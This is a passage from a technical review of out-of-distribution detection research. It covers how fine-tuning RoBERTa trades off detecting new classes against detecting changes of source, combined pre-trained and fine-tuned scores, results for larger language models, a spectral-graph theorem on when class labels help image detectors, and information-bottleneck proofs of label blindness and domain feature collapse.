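| Accuracy on ID data | 79.1% → 85.8% | 93.8% → 93.9% | 74.5% → 89.0% |
| Angle to own class mean | 24.3° → 14.3° | 21.8° → 14.3° | 38.3° → 23.6° |
| Angle between class means | 89.8° → 92.2° | 87.0° → 130.3° | 86.4° → 92.0° |
| Mahalanobis FPR95 | 22.1% → 28.5% | 25.4% → 61.8% | 62.6% → 47.9% |

The clusters became tighter in all three cases, but detection improved only for the new classes. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that early stopping, or ending training before accuracy has fully levelled off, is a good compromise. The strongest evidence for this is in the IMDB column, where nine further epochs added a tenth of a point of accuracy and more than doubled FPR95. On 20NewsGroups, accuracy was already 85.1% by the fourth epoch, with an FPR95 of 23.8%, so the last six epochs also brought little benefit.

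Early stopping can't prevent most of the rise in FPR95 against RTE, which went from zero to 22% in the first epoch and rose only six more points afterwards. For the news categories, stopping early would have made detection worse with the Mahalanobis distance. With nearest neighbours, it would have made almost no difference to detection, because AUROC was 0.927 after one epoch and 0.924 after ten, but it would have made the classifier much less accurate.

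The decline is also specific to distance-based scores. Over the same ten epochs, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability against RTE rose from 0.757 to 0.833, though it stayed well below that of the Mahalanobis score, which fell from 0.961 to 0.945. ID-OOD separability also rose on this pair, from 26.6° to 29.7°. The average RTE text therefore moved further from the classes while detection with the Mahalanobis score got worse, presumably because a minority of texts moved closer.

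One way to keep the pre-trained features is to freeze the network and train only a new last layer. Uppaal and colleagues tried this on 20NewsGroups and got about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, so RoBERTa's original features are not good enough for the classification task itself.

### What fine-tuning removes

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), Chen, Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more systematic comparison. They tested RoBERTa on eight pairs of datasets and averaged the results over five random seeds. In four pairs, the task is the same but the OOD inputs come from a different source. These pairs use either SST-2 and IMDB or two collections of online comments, some of them toxic. In the other four, the OOD inputs belong to new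 classes of news or user requests. Fine-tuning raised the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score from 30% to 81% when the source changed, and lowered it from 71% to 34% for new classes. Nearest-neighbour scores gave almost the same result.

Their explanation concerns what they call task-agnostic features, which are general properties of language that do not help with the classification task. To check whether fine-tuning destroys these features, they saved copies of the network during training on SST-2 and trained small classifiers on the features of each copy. One classifier predicted sentence length, and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell.

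Many things change during fine-tuning, so two declines at the same time are weak evidence that one causes the other. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by testing three training methods that preserve general features. If losing those features causes the damage, the methods should reduce it, and all three did. The best one trains the last layer alone before training the whole network, so that a badly fitted last layer doesn't distort the features at the start. It lowered FPR95 on changed sources from 81% to 60%, still twice the pre-trained model's 30%, and raised FPR95 on new classes from 34% to 42%.

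Chen and colleagues also tested a contrastive loss with a margin, which stops pushing two classes apart once they are far enough apart. With this loss, FPR95 was 52% on changed sources, much better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 38% on new classes, only slightly worse. But nearly all of the improvement came from the film reviews. When the ID data were Wikipedia comments and the OOD inputs were tweets, FPR95 was 97% with the margin and 96% without it.

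### Do the perfect scores come from text length?

The pre-trained model's FPR95 of zero on six datasets may mean that the datasets are too easy. Their texts differ greatly in length. Chen and colleagues report an average of 289 words or word pieces per text in 20NewsGroups, 48 in RTE and 19 in SST-2. A detector could probably separate such texts without a language model.

Results with a much cruder score confirm that length helps a lot in telling the datasets apart. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the raw probability that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, assigns to a text. This probability is a product of one factor per word piece, each below 1, so long texts almost always get lower probabilities than short ones. With 20NewsGroups as ID data, the AUROC was 0.008 against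 SST-2 and 0.063 against RTE. Flagging the most probable texts instead of the least probable would therefore have given 0.992 and 0.937. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the length of the newsgroup posts, and flagging short texts would presumably work about as well.

But length can't account for everything. IMDB reviews average 230 words or word pieces, close to the newsgroup posts, and the reversed score would have an AUROC of only 0.245 on them. Pre-trained RoBERTa still wrongly accepted only 1.2% of the reviews, although this was the one 20NewsGroups pair on which its FPR95 was above zero. Something other than length must distinguish the reviews from the posts, such as the topics or the layout of a newsgroup post.

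The near-perfect scores do not carry over to all other pairs. When Chen and colleagues used SST-2 as the ID dataset and mostly short texts as OOD inputs, pre-trained RoBERTa had an average FPR95 of 36%, compared with 0.01% when 20NewsGroups was the ID dataset. On two collections of online comments, whose average lengths are 17 and 68, it was 44% in one direction and 74% in the other. Fine-tuning raised these three rates to 49%, 88% and 96% respectively. So fine-tuning still makes detection worse where length is a weaker clue, but the title of Uppaal and colleagues' paper, which calls pre-trained models "near perfect", is too optimistic about domain shifts in general. Cutting all texts to the same length before testing would better show how much of the remaining performance is due to length.

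### Combining the two models

Since nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will occur, Chen and colleagues propose keeping both versions of the network. They compute the Mahalanobis distance of an input in the pre-trained features, $d_{\text{pre}}$, and in the fine-tuned features, $d_{\text{ft}}$. The two distances are on different scales, so they subtract the average distance of held-out ID data, $m$, divide by its standard deviation, $s$, and take the mean:

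$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Suppose an input is four standard deviations above the ID mean by one distance and at the mean by the other. The average of the two standardized distances is then 2. If the distances are uncorrelated on ID data, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the input is still 2.8 standard deviations out. Averaging weakens a warning from one model but usually doesn't cancel it.

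The combined score, which Chen and colleagues call GNOME, had an average FPR95 of 37% on changed sources and 36% on new classes. The better single model for each kind of shift had a somewhat lower rate (30% and 34%), but over all eight pairs GNOME averaged 36.5%, against 50% for the pre-trained model alone and 57% for the fine-tuned one. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models averaged 55%, so the gain comes from combining two different kinds of features rather than from using more models.

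The method requires a second pass through a network for every input, which many applications could accommodate. It can't detect inputs that both models miss. With Wikipedia comments as ID data and tweets as OOD inputs, its FPR95 was 86%. Joining the two sets of features into one vector before computing a distance worked less well, raising FPR95 on new classes by about 20 points.

### Larger language models

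RoBERTa is small compared with later language models, so the trade-off might disappear in larger ones. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of at least 0.99 whenever the OOD inputs came from other datasets. This held even with SST-2 as the ID dataset, where RoBERTa had done much worse and where most of the OOD texts are short, like those in SST-2.

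New classes remained harder to detect. When Liu and colleagues split the banking requests in CLINC150 by class, the AUROC was 0.896 for the smallest LLaMA and 0.951 for the largest. Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes considerably, as it had for RoBERTa. Fine-tuning did less harm when the model learned to write out the class name as text than when its features were fed into a new classification layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out the name keeps training closer to what the model did before, and they found that detection could then stay stable while accuracy rose.

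Work from 2026 also found that new classes are harder to detect and that larger models detect them better. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports that performance on CLINC150 dropped sharply for a model with 2 billion parameters and less so for one with 9 billion. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a single Gaussian, without labels, to the features of Qwen3 models that had not been fine-tuned. On CLINC150, AUROC rose from 0.791 with BERT to 0.856 with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 0.903 with the largest (4 billion). With SST-2-style reviews as ID data and other collections as OOD inputs, the larger models did not improve on BERT, which reached 0.965 compared with 0.951 for the largest Qwen3 model.

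Barkley and colleagues conclude that strong detection no longer requires labels or fine-tuning. Their evidence for text doesn't quite support this, because the fine-tuned BERT models in their comparison had not learned the class labels either. Zhang and colleagues included a detector that uses labels, a fine-tuned model with a Mahalanobis score by Podolskiy and colleagues. It reached an AUROC of 0.982 on CLINC150, compared with 0.903 for the largest Qwen3 model, although the two studies may have divided the data differently.

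Zhang and colleagues' own method also combines a pre-trained model with a fine-tuned one, but it doesn't use class labels. They fine-tune Llama 2 to predict the words of the ID texts, and use the original Llama 2 as the background model in a likelihood ratio like that of Ren and colleagues. The effect of length largely cancels in the ratio, and the AUROC on the 20NewsGroups pairs was about 1.

On new classes, this label-free ratio did better than the label-based detector in one dataset and worse in another. On SNIPS, a set of spoken requests with five ID classes, its AUROC was 0.993, against 0.978 for the label-based detector. On CLINC150, which has 150 classes, its AUROC was 0.917 against 0.982, and its FPR95 was 38% against 9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. This is plausible, because telling 150 kinds of request apart requires many more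 class-specific features than telling five apart, so a new request is more likely to differ from every known class in at least one of them. But two datasets are too few to be sure, and CLINC150 differs from SNIPS in other ways, including how its creators chose the OOD requests.

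## An image model trained with and without labels

To isolate the effect of labels, one can train the same kind of network twice from scratch on the same images, once with class labels and once without. This is a better test than comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning, because those two versions also differ in the text they have trained on. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran the image test on small photographs and derived a theorem about when labels help. They conclude that labels help most when the OOD inputs closely resemble the training data. Their experiments are good evidence that labels usually help, but much weaker evidence about when they help.

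### A graph of images

A network can learn from images without labels through contrastive learning. The developer makes altered copies of each photograph, called augmentations, by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. The developer then trains the network to give similar features to copies of the same photograph and different features to copies of different photographs.

Du and colleagues describe this kind of training with a graph. Its vertices are all the augmented ID images, $N$ in total. Let $T(x \mid \bar x)$ be the probability that augmenting the photograph $\bar x$ produces the image $x$. Without labels, the weight of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is

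$$\zeta^{(u)}_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\, T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x),$$

the probability that one randomly chosen photograph produces both. Two crops of the same cat have a strong link, and a cat and a truck have almost none. Labels add a second term:

$$\zeta^{(l)}_{xx'} = \phi_u\,\zeta^{(u)}_{xx'} + \phi_l \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\bar x,\,\bar x' \in \text{class } i}\; T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x').$$

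The link between two images now also gains weight if the images can come from different photographs of the same class. The constants $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set how much each kind of link counts.

### From the graph to features

The edge weights form an $N \times N$ matrix. Dividing each entry by the square roots of the two images' total weights gives a normalised matrix $\tilde A$, in which heavily linked images no longer dominate. The features are then $k$ numbers per image, the rows of a matrix $F$, chosen so that products of features reproduce the links as well as possible:

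$$\min_F \; \lVert \tilde A - FF^\top \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The solution uses the $k$ eigenvectors of $\tilde A$ with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values over the images, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the links follow that pattern. Du and colleagues prove that solving this problem is equivalent to minimising a contrastive loss, which a neural network can do without ever writing down the matrix. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, had earlier used the same approach to study when known classes help a model discover unknown ones.

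A made-up example with four images shows what labels change. The images are a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. Each has a link of 1 to itself, 0.4 to the other animal in the same setting, 0.2 to the same animal in the other setting, and 0.1 to the image that differs in both. Labels add 0.3 to every link within a class, including each image's link to itself. The eigenvalues before normalisation, which doesn't change their order, are as follows:

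| Pattern over the four images | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for all | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Indoors against outdoors | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cats against dogs | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Indoor cat and outdoor dog against the other two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a network has room for only two features, it keeps only the setting when trained without labels and only the animal when trained with them. A real network has room for many more features, so it may keep both, but labels still increase the weight of the animal, which identifies the class, relative to the setting, which the classes share.

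OOD images are not in the graph, because training never sees them. Du and colleagues describe $M$ of them by a matrix $\tilde A_{OI}$ of their similarities to the ID images, and choose their features $F_{\text{ood}}$ to fit those similarities while the ID features stay fixed:

$$\min_{F_{\text{ood}}} \; \lVert \tilde A_{OI} - F_{\text{ood}}F^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

A strange image therefore gets features close to those of the training images it resembles, to the extent that the retained features capture the resemblance. In the four-image example with labels, two new images with the same total similarity to the cats and the same total similarity to the dogs get identical features, even if their settings differ. This fit is a model of how a network treats unfamiliar input. A real network computes features from pixels, and the training loss does not force those features to match the fit.

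### The theorem

To measure how well the features separate ID from OOD inputs, Du and colleagues use a linear probe, a linear classifier that learns to tell the two groups apart from labelled examples of both. Its error $R$ is the lowest that any such classifier can reach. Since $R$ is hard to analyse, they work with an upper bound $\bar R$, which depends on how badly a linear regression on the features fits the ID and OOD labels. The gain from class labels is then

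$$G = \bar R(\text{without labels}) - \bar R(\text{with labels}) \;\geq\; \frac{C\,\phi_l}{N+M}\,\epsilon,$$

with $C$ a positive constant. Theorem 2 gives a simple lower limit for $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon \;\geq\; \Big[\,1 + \lVert \tilde A_{OI}\rVert_F^2\,\big(2N^2 - \lVert \tilde A\rVert_F^2\big)\Big]\,\lVert q\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\tilde A$ and $\tilde A_{OI}$ are the matrices without labels, and $q$ records how likely each ID image is to arise by augmenting a photograph of each class. The theorem also requires the $k$-th eigenvalue to be more than $k$ times the next one, so that the retained patterns clearly dominate the rest. Du and colleagues read three conditions off the formula. Labels help most when

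1. the ID images have only sparse links to one another without labels, which makes $\lVert \tilde A\rVert_F$ small;
2. the OOD images have strong links to the ID images, as in near-OOD detection, which makes $\lVert \tilde A_{OI}\rVert_F$ large;
3. the ID images have strong links to the labelled images of the various classes, which makes $\lVert q\rVert_F$ large.

The condition on sparse links has almost no effect in the formula. The squared entries of a normalised matrix add up to at most $N$, so with 120 images the formula subtracts at most 120 from a $2N^2$ of 28,800. This bound also means the bracket is always positive, so the theorem can never predict that labels will do harm.

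The proof needs strong assumptions. It calculates how fast $\bar R$ falls as $\phi_l$ rises from zero and multiplies this rate by $\phi_l$. This is accurate only when labels have little weight, whereas an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy uses only labels. The theorem therefore describes the effect of adding a little clustering, and doesn't show whether very tight clusters help.

To get from the full bound to Theorem 2, Du and colleagues also set $T(x \mid \bar x)$ to the same value for every pair of ID images. That removes the difference between images of one class and images of different classes, which is what the labels are supposed to reinforce. And they assume that the top $k$ patterns without labels already contain the class patterns. In the four-image example, the top two do not, so the theorem does not cover the case in which labels rescue a feature that training without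 them would drop. (For an extreme form of this case, in which the training objective carries no information about the labels, Yang et al. (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove that detection without labels fails.)

$\bar R$ is also only an upper bound on the error, so labels could lower $\bar R$ from 0.6 to 0.4 while the error rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Given this and the other gaps, Theorem 2 is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as a guarantee.

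### A simulation with three classes

Du and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three ID classes of 40 points each. The augmentation weights are about 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 within the three classes and about 0.1 between classes, with random noise. Near-OOD points have random similarities to the ID points of up to 0.5, and far-OOD points have similarities of up to 0.2. The label weight $\phi_l$ is half $\phi_u$, and each point gets two features.

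The probe's error on near-OOD points was 0.09 after training without labels and 0 after training with them. On far-OOD points, it was 0 in both cases. In the model, a far-OOD point has weak links to everything, so its features are closer to zero than those of ID points and it stands out even without labels. A near-OOD point has features about as large as those of ID points and can overlap with classes that are loosely clustered. Training with labels pulls the classes together, which leaves the near-OOD point outside them.

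The simulation makes this outcome likely because its OOD points have random similarities to the ID points, and the labels strengthen their links to all three classes by the same rule. In practice, near-OOD inputs often resemble one class more than the others, like the dogs that landed among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the simulation includes no such inputs.

Du and colleagues also varied the links within the ID data. With slightly weaker links inside each class, labels lowered the probe's error from 0.16 to 0.02, a reduction of 0.14, compared with 0.09 before the change. The larger reduction agrees with the condition on sparse links, but Theorem 2 can hardly explain it, because the sum of squared entries in $\tilde A$ fell from about 1.44 to 1.35, which changes the bracket by a few parts in a million.

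### Photographs from CIFAR-100

For the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with each version of the contrastive loss. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on its features. In the easier setting, they trained the probe on 75% of an OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. In the harder setting, they trained it on 300,000 assorted images and tested it on OOD datasets it had not seen. In an appendix, they replaced the probe with the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, using $k = 25$.

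The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs, without labels and then with them. CIFAR-10 is the near-OOD dataset and the other five are far-OOD. (LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes, here either cropped or resized.)

| OOD data | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on other images | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.93 → 89.01 | 55.42 → 67.72 | 58.57 → 74.31 |
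| SVHN | 99.96 → 99.97 | 77.09 → 82.97 | 93.85 → 86.31 |
| Textures | 99.80 → 99.86 | 70.94 → 75.15 | 61.68 → 81.11 |
| Places365 | 99.98 → 99.99 | 79.85 → 85.03 | 70.68 → 85.28 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.95 → 99.91 | 77.57 → 82.71 | 57.91 → 85.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 99.20 → 99.35 | 83.43 → 89.49 | 75.50 → 83.23 |

In the easier setting, labels added 3.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN, a contrast that Du and colleagues emphasise. But the SVHN score without labels was already within 0.04 points of perfect, so it can't show whether labels matter less for far-OOD inputs. Labels removed about a fifth of the shortfall from a perfect score on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on SVHN, although the SVHN gain is well within the variation between runs.

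In the harder setting, which leaves more room for improvement, Du and colleagues report a gain of 12.3 points on CIFAR-10. That is about twice the largest gain on a far-OOD dataset, 6.06 points on the cropped LSUN scenes. This is the paper's best evidence for its claim about near-OOD inputs, but the size of the gain again depends partly on the starting point, since without labels the probe was barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10. As a share of the shortfall from a perfect score, the gain was 28% on CIFAR-10, 26% on both SVHN and Places365, and 37% on the cropped LSUN scenes.

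FPR95 shows the opposite pattern. In the harder setting, labels lowered it by only 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, from 94.5% to 91.1%, which leaves the detector almost useless at that threshold. Labels lowered it by between 7 and 12 points on four of the five far-OOD datasets and did not improve it on Textures.

The pattern is not much clearer with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD dataset. In the harder setting, labels raised AUROC from 86.7% to 92.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.7% to 98.4% on SVHN, so the gain was slightly larger on the far-OOD dataset. On Textures, AUROC fell by half a percentage point.

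### What an ordinary detector gains

A deployed detector has no labelled sample of the OOD inputs it will receive. The probe in the easier setting has one, so its score shows whether the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, but is only weak evidence of whether a detector could find that difference without such a sample. The probe in the harder setting is closer to practice, but it still needs a large collection of outliers for training, whereas nearest neighbours need only the ID data.

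A linear probe can also miss new classes that lie between the training classes, even though a distance-based detector would catch them, as in the two-coordinate example. A practical detector's error can therefore be higher or lower than the probe's.

With nearest neighbours, labels helped on five of the six datasets, often by much more than with the probe. The gain was 15.7 points on CIFAR-10 and averaged 12.4 on the far-OOD datasets. When CIFAR-10 was the training data, the corresponding gains were 9.0 and 7.8. Near-OOD inputs gained a little more than the far-OOD average both times, but the far-OOD results ranged from a gain of 28 points on the resized LSUN scenes to a loss of 7.5 on SVHN.

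The most informative result in the table is for SVHN, where the network's FPR95 on house numbers rose from 27% without labels to 55% with them. House numbers differ from the CIFAR photographs in general appearance as well as in class. Training on labels had not removed the shared features that capture this difference, because the probe separated SVHN almost perfectly using the features of the network trained with labels. However, house numbers had moved closer to the training images in the distances that the nearest-neighbour score uses.

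Labels had the opposite effect on detecting the same house-number images (SVHN) when the training data were CIFAR-10, raising the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 88.1% to 97.8%. Calling SVHN "far-OOD" cannot explain both results. The number of classes might matter, but Du and colleagues also changed the method between the two datasets. They took features from the layer before the projection for CIFAR-10 and from the projection itself for CIFAR-100. The projection is the extra layer on which contrastive training computes its loss. They also used different values of $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$. Running both datasets with both layers would show how much of the reversal comes from the choice of layer.

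On the whole, labels were much better for detection here than in the text experiments, where fine-tuning made changes of source harder to detect. This is probably because the image features learned without labels separated sources much less well than RoBERTa's features did before fine-tuning. RoBERTa was pretrained on text from many sources, while the image network without labels was trained only on 32-by-32-pixel photographs from one dataset. Its nearest-neighbour AUROC on resized LSUN scenes was just 57.9%. The far-OOD images also contain new classes, so features that separate the training classes could help to detect them.

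### Does similarity predict the gain?

Du and colleagues also tried to measure the quantities in Theorem 2 directly. With CIFAR-100 as training data, $\lVert \tilde A_{OI}\rVert_F$ was 2,334 for SVHN, where the probe's error fell by 0.00, and 2,739 for CIFAR-10, where it fell by 0.08. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the values were 2,583 for SVHN and 2,876 for CIFAR-100, with reductions of 0.00 and 0.14. In both pairs, the dataset with the larger value had the larger reduction, as the theorem implies. But the formula depends on the square of this quantity, so with everything else equal its value would be only 38% higher for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN in the first pair, which hardly accounts for a gain on one dataset and none on the other. Two OOD datasets are also too few to separate the effect of similarity from the effects of other differences between house numbers and photographs of animals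 and vehicles.

The links within the ID data were measured at different points in training. Between epochs 40 and 240 on CIFAR-100, $\lVert \tilde A\rVert_F$ fell from 20,191 to 14,810, while the gain from labels rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The direction agrees with the theorem, but almost everything about a network changes over 200 epochs, so the larger gain may have other causes.

These values also can't come from the matrix in the theorem. A normalised matrix would need more than 400 million images to reach 20,191, and CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images. The theorem's graph also depends only on the images, the augmentations and the labels, so it should not change during training. Du and colleagues presumably measured similarities between the network's features instead. The result would then be an observation about how features develop, which may well be useful, but it does not test the bound.

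The measurements of the gain raise a similar problem. The theorem concerns $\bar R$, whereas the reductions for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are differences in the reported probe error. In the harder setting, that "error" reaches 1.05 on Textures, so it is probably the probe's average loss, since a share of mistakes can't exceed 1. Only the simulation compares individual values of the bound and the gain. As the similarity between OOD and ID points rose, the gain went from 0.09 to 0.61 and the bound stayed within 0.06 of it. The match is impressively close, but Du and colleagues designed the setting themselves.

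### Wrong labels and unlabelled data from use

The theorem assumes that every label is correct, which is rarely guaranteed in large datasets. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Humblot-Renaux et al., 2024) studied detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels and found that existing methods do poorly at separating OOD inputs from ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In the graph, a wrong label adds weight between images of different classes, which works against the clustering that correct labels produce.

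*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* starts from the premise that labels can significantly improve detection, and examines which shifts a given set of training categories makes detectable at all. Theorem 2 does not show this directly, because it reduces all the similarities between OOD and ID images to a single number, $\lVert \tilde A_{OI}\rVert_F$. Two OOD datasets can have the same value even if one closely resembles a single training class and the other resembles every class a little.

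Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, extend the graph to include unlabelled data from deployment, which mix ordinary ID inputs, known classes in a new style, and new classes. In their example, the known classes are angels and tigers, shown in sketches. The model should still recognise a painted tiger as a tiger but reject a panda. Since the graph now includes the OOD inputs, their features come from the same eigenvectors as the rest, and the separate fit to $\tilde A_{OI}$ is unnecessary. Across five datasets of new classes, the method's FPR95 was on average 8.34 points lower than that of SCONE, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled deployment data.

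Wang and Li also replace the probe with a measure that needs no classifier, the average squared distance between the features of ID inputs and those of inputs from new classes:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_{\text{ID}}) - f(x_{\text{new}})\rVert^2.$$

A larger $S(f)$ does not necessarily mean better detection, although it is meant to. For independent draws, $S(f)$ equals the squared distance between the two groups' means plus the total variance of each group. Moving the training classes further apart increases the variance of the ID features and can therefore raise $S(f)$ even if every panda lies in the middle of the tiger cluster.

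## What training without labels misses and what training with labels discards

Class labels helped in most of the image tests that Du and colleagues ran, but in the text experiments, fine-tuning on labels made changes of source harder to detect. Two theorems describe the extreme cases. In one, features learned without labels contain no information about the classes, so a detector can't flag inputs from a new class. In the other, features learned with labels contain no information about the domain (the kind or source of the input), so a detector can't flag inputs from a different domain. Experiments confirm both weaknesses to some degree, but the networks seem to shrink unneeded features rather than erase them, and a suitable detector can often still use what is left.

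### The information bottleneck

Both proofs rely on mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits.

Suppose that photographs show one of four people with one of four facial expressions, and that all sixteen combinations are equally common. A network has to name the person, $y$. Its features $z$ are sufficient for this task if

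$$I(x;y \mid z) = 0,$$

which means that the photograph $x$ tells someone who already has $z$ nothing more about the person. Features that record both the person and the expression are sufficient, and so are features that record only the person. Only the latter are minimal, because one can compute them from any other sufficient features and they contain nothing superfluous.

The information bottleneck is the idea that learning compresses the input as far as the task allows. As a loss to minimise, it is

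$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the task counts relative to compression. With $\beta = 2$, the example gives these values:

| What the features record | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and expression | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Person only | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Expression only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recording only the person has the lowest loss. (With $\beta$ below 1, recording nothing would have the lowest loss, so both theorems require sufficiency as a separate condition.)

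### Label blindness

Yang et al. split the input into two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task depends only on $x_1$, and the class labels depend only on $x_2$. In the example, the task is to name the person and the classes are the expressions. Yang et al. prove that any sufficient features that minimise the bottleneck loss satisfy

$$I(x_2; z) = 0.$$

The proof compares the losses of all sufficient features. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$. Sufficient features all contain the same information about the task, so the last term of the loss is the same for all of them and only $H(z)$ differs. Any information about $x_2$ beyond what the task needs would raise $H(z)$. The features with the lowest loss therefore contain nothing about the expression, which Yang et al. call label blindness.

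Choosing the training classes differently doesn't help. Since person and expression are independent, leaving out all surprised faces does not change how often each person appears, and recording the expression in the features would still only raise the loss. The features of a surprised face then have the same distribution as those of familiar expressions, so every detector that uses them has an AUROC of 0.5. This last step assumes that the network treats a new expression as it treated the old ones, which seems likely because it learned to ignore differences in expression among the training faces.

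Two parts of a real input are rarely fully independent. Yang et al. use Fano's inequality to cover features that contain a little information about the labels. Take the yes-or-no question of whether an input is OOD, with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. If the features contain $I$ bits of information about the answer, then any rule that errs with probability $e$ satisfies

$$H_b(e) \geq 1 - I, \qquad H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

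With no information, the error rate is 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. By this inequality, a low error rate proves that the features contain information, but a high one doesn't prove that they lack it, because the detector may be poor.

### The Adjacent OOD test

Most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different dataset, which usually differs from the training data in much more than its classes, so a detector can do well without any information about the labels. For their Adjacent OOD test, Yang et al. instead hold out a random quarter of the classes in one dataset as OOD and train on the rest. The training and OOD inputs then overlap as much as possible, and the same face may even appear in both with different expressions. Yang et al. argue that almost no deployed system can rule out inputs of this kind. A collection of disease images compiled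 today, for example, can't include diseases that emerge later.

They used three datasets: about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, 16,185 photographs of 196 models of car, and 101,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food. The labelled baseline is a ResNet-50 with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Two networks of the same type trained without labels. One learned by contrastive training, and the other by predicting how far an image had been rotated. For these networks, Yang et al. measured the distance to nearby training images or the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all the training data. They also tested a diffusion model, which fills in masked parts of an image and flags the image if the result differs too much from the original. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three random splits:

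| Training and score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| Diffusion, squared pixel difference | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.525 |

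Training with labels improved detection on all three datasets. On faces and cars, the methods without labels did little or no better than guessing. Even with labels, FPR95 was between 81% and 89%, so none of these detectors would be much use in practice.

The rotation results fit the theorem best. A network can detect whether a face is upside down without encoding its expression, so the training task is nearly independent of the labels, and the scores are close to 0.5.

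Contrastive training does not meet the theorem's condition, because the network learns to match two altered copies of one photograph among copies of many others. Both copies usually show the same expression, which helps the network match them, so fully sufficient features would have to contain it. The low scores on faces must therefore have another cause. The network may have matched the copies by easier cues, such as the person's identity, and learned little about expressions. Yang et al. suggest this, and a heat map from one of their contrastive networks supports it by showing little response around the mouth and eyebrows. Alternatively, the features may contain the expression in a form that the detectors missed. The Mahalanobis score used here has a single centre, and in the two-coordinate example a detector of that kind could not find a new class between the old ones. Training a small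 classifier to read the expression from the features would help decide between these explanations.

Yang et al. also tested CLIPN, a model trained on captioned images from the web. The best of its three scores had an AUROC of 0.81 on cars and 0.85 on food, better than the labelled baseline, but only 0.44 on faces. Yang et al. attribute the difference to the captions, since many name the make and model of a car, while images captioned "angry" may show a fist instead of a face. Captions can apparently substitute for labels when they describe the relevant distinction.

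How much a network misses without labels also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contrastive training compared reasonably well with the labelled baseline in the same test. Yang et al. suggest that those classes look more different from one another and that contrastive training is better at learning the features that separate them.

### Domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse*, by the same three researchers and two others, applies the argument to ordinary training with labels. Now the class labels are the task, and the input consists of class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of each other. All the training data come from one domain, such as chest X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another, so features that are sufficient and minimal satisfy

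$$I(x_d; z) = 0.$$

The proof is almost the same as for label blindness. In the paper's example, a classifier might label the purple cartoon character Barney a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

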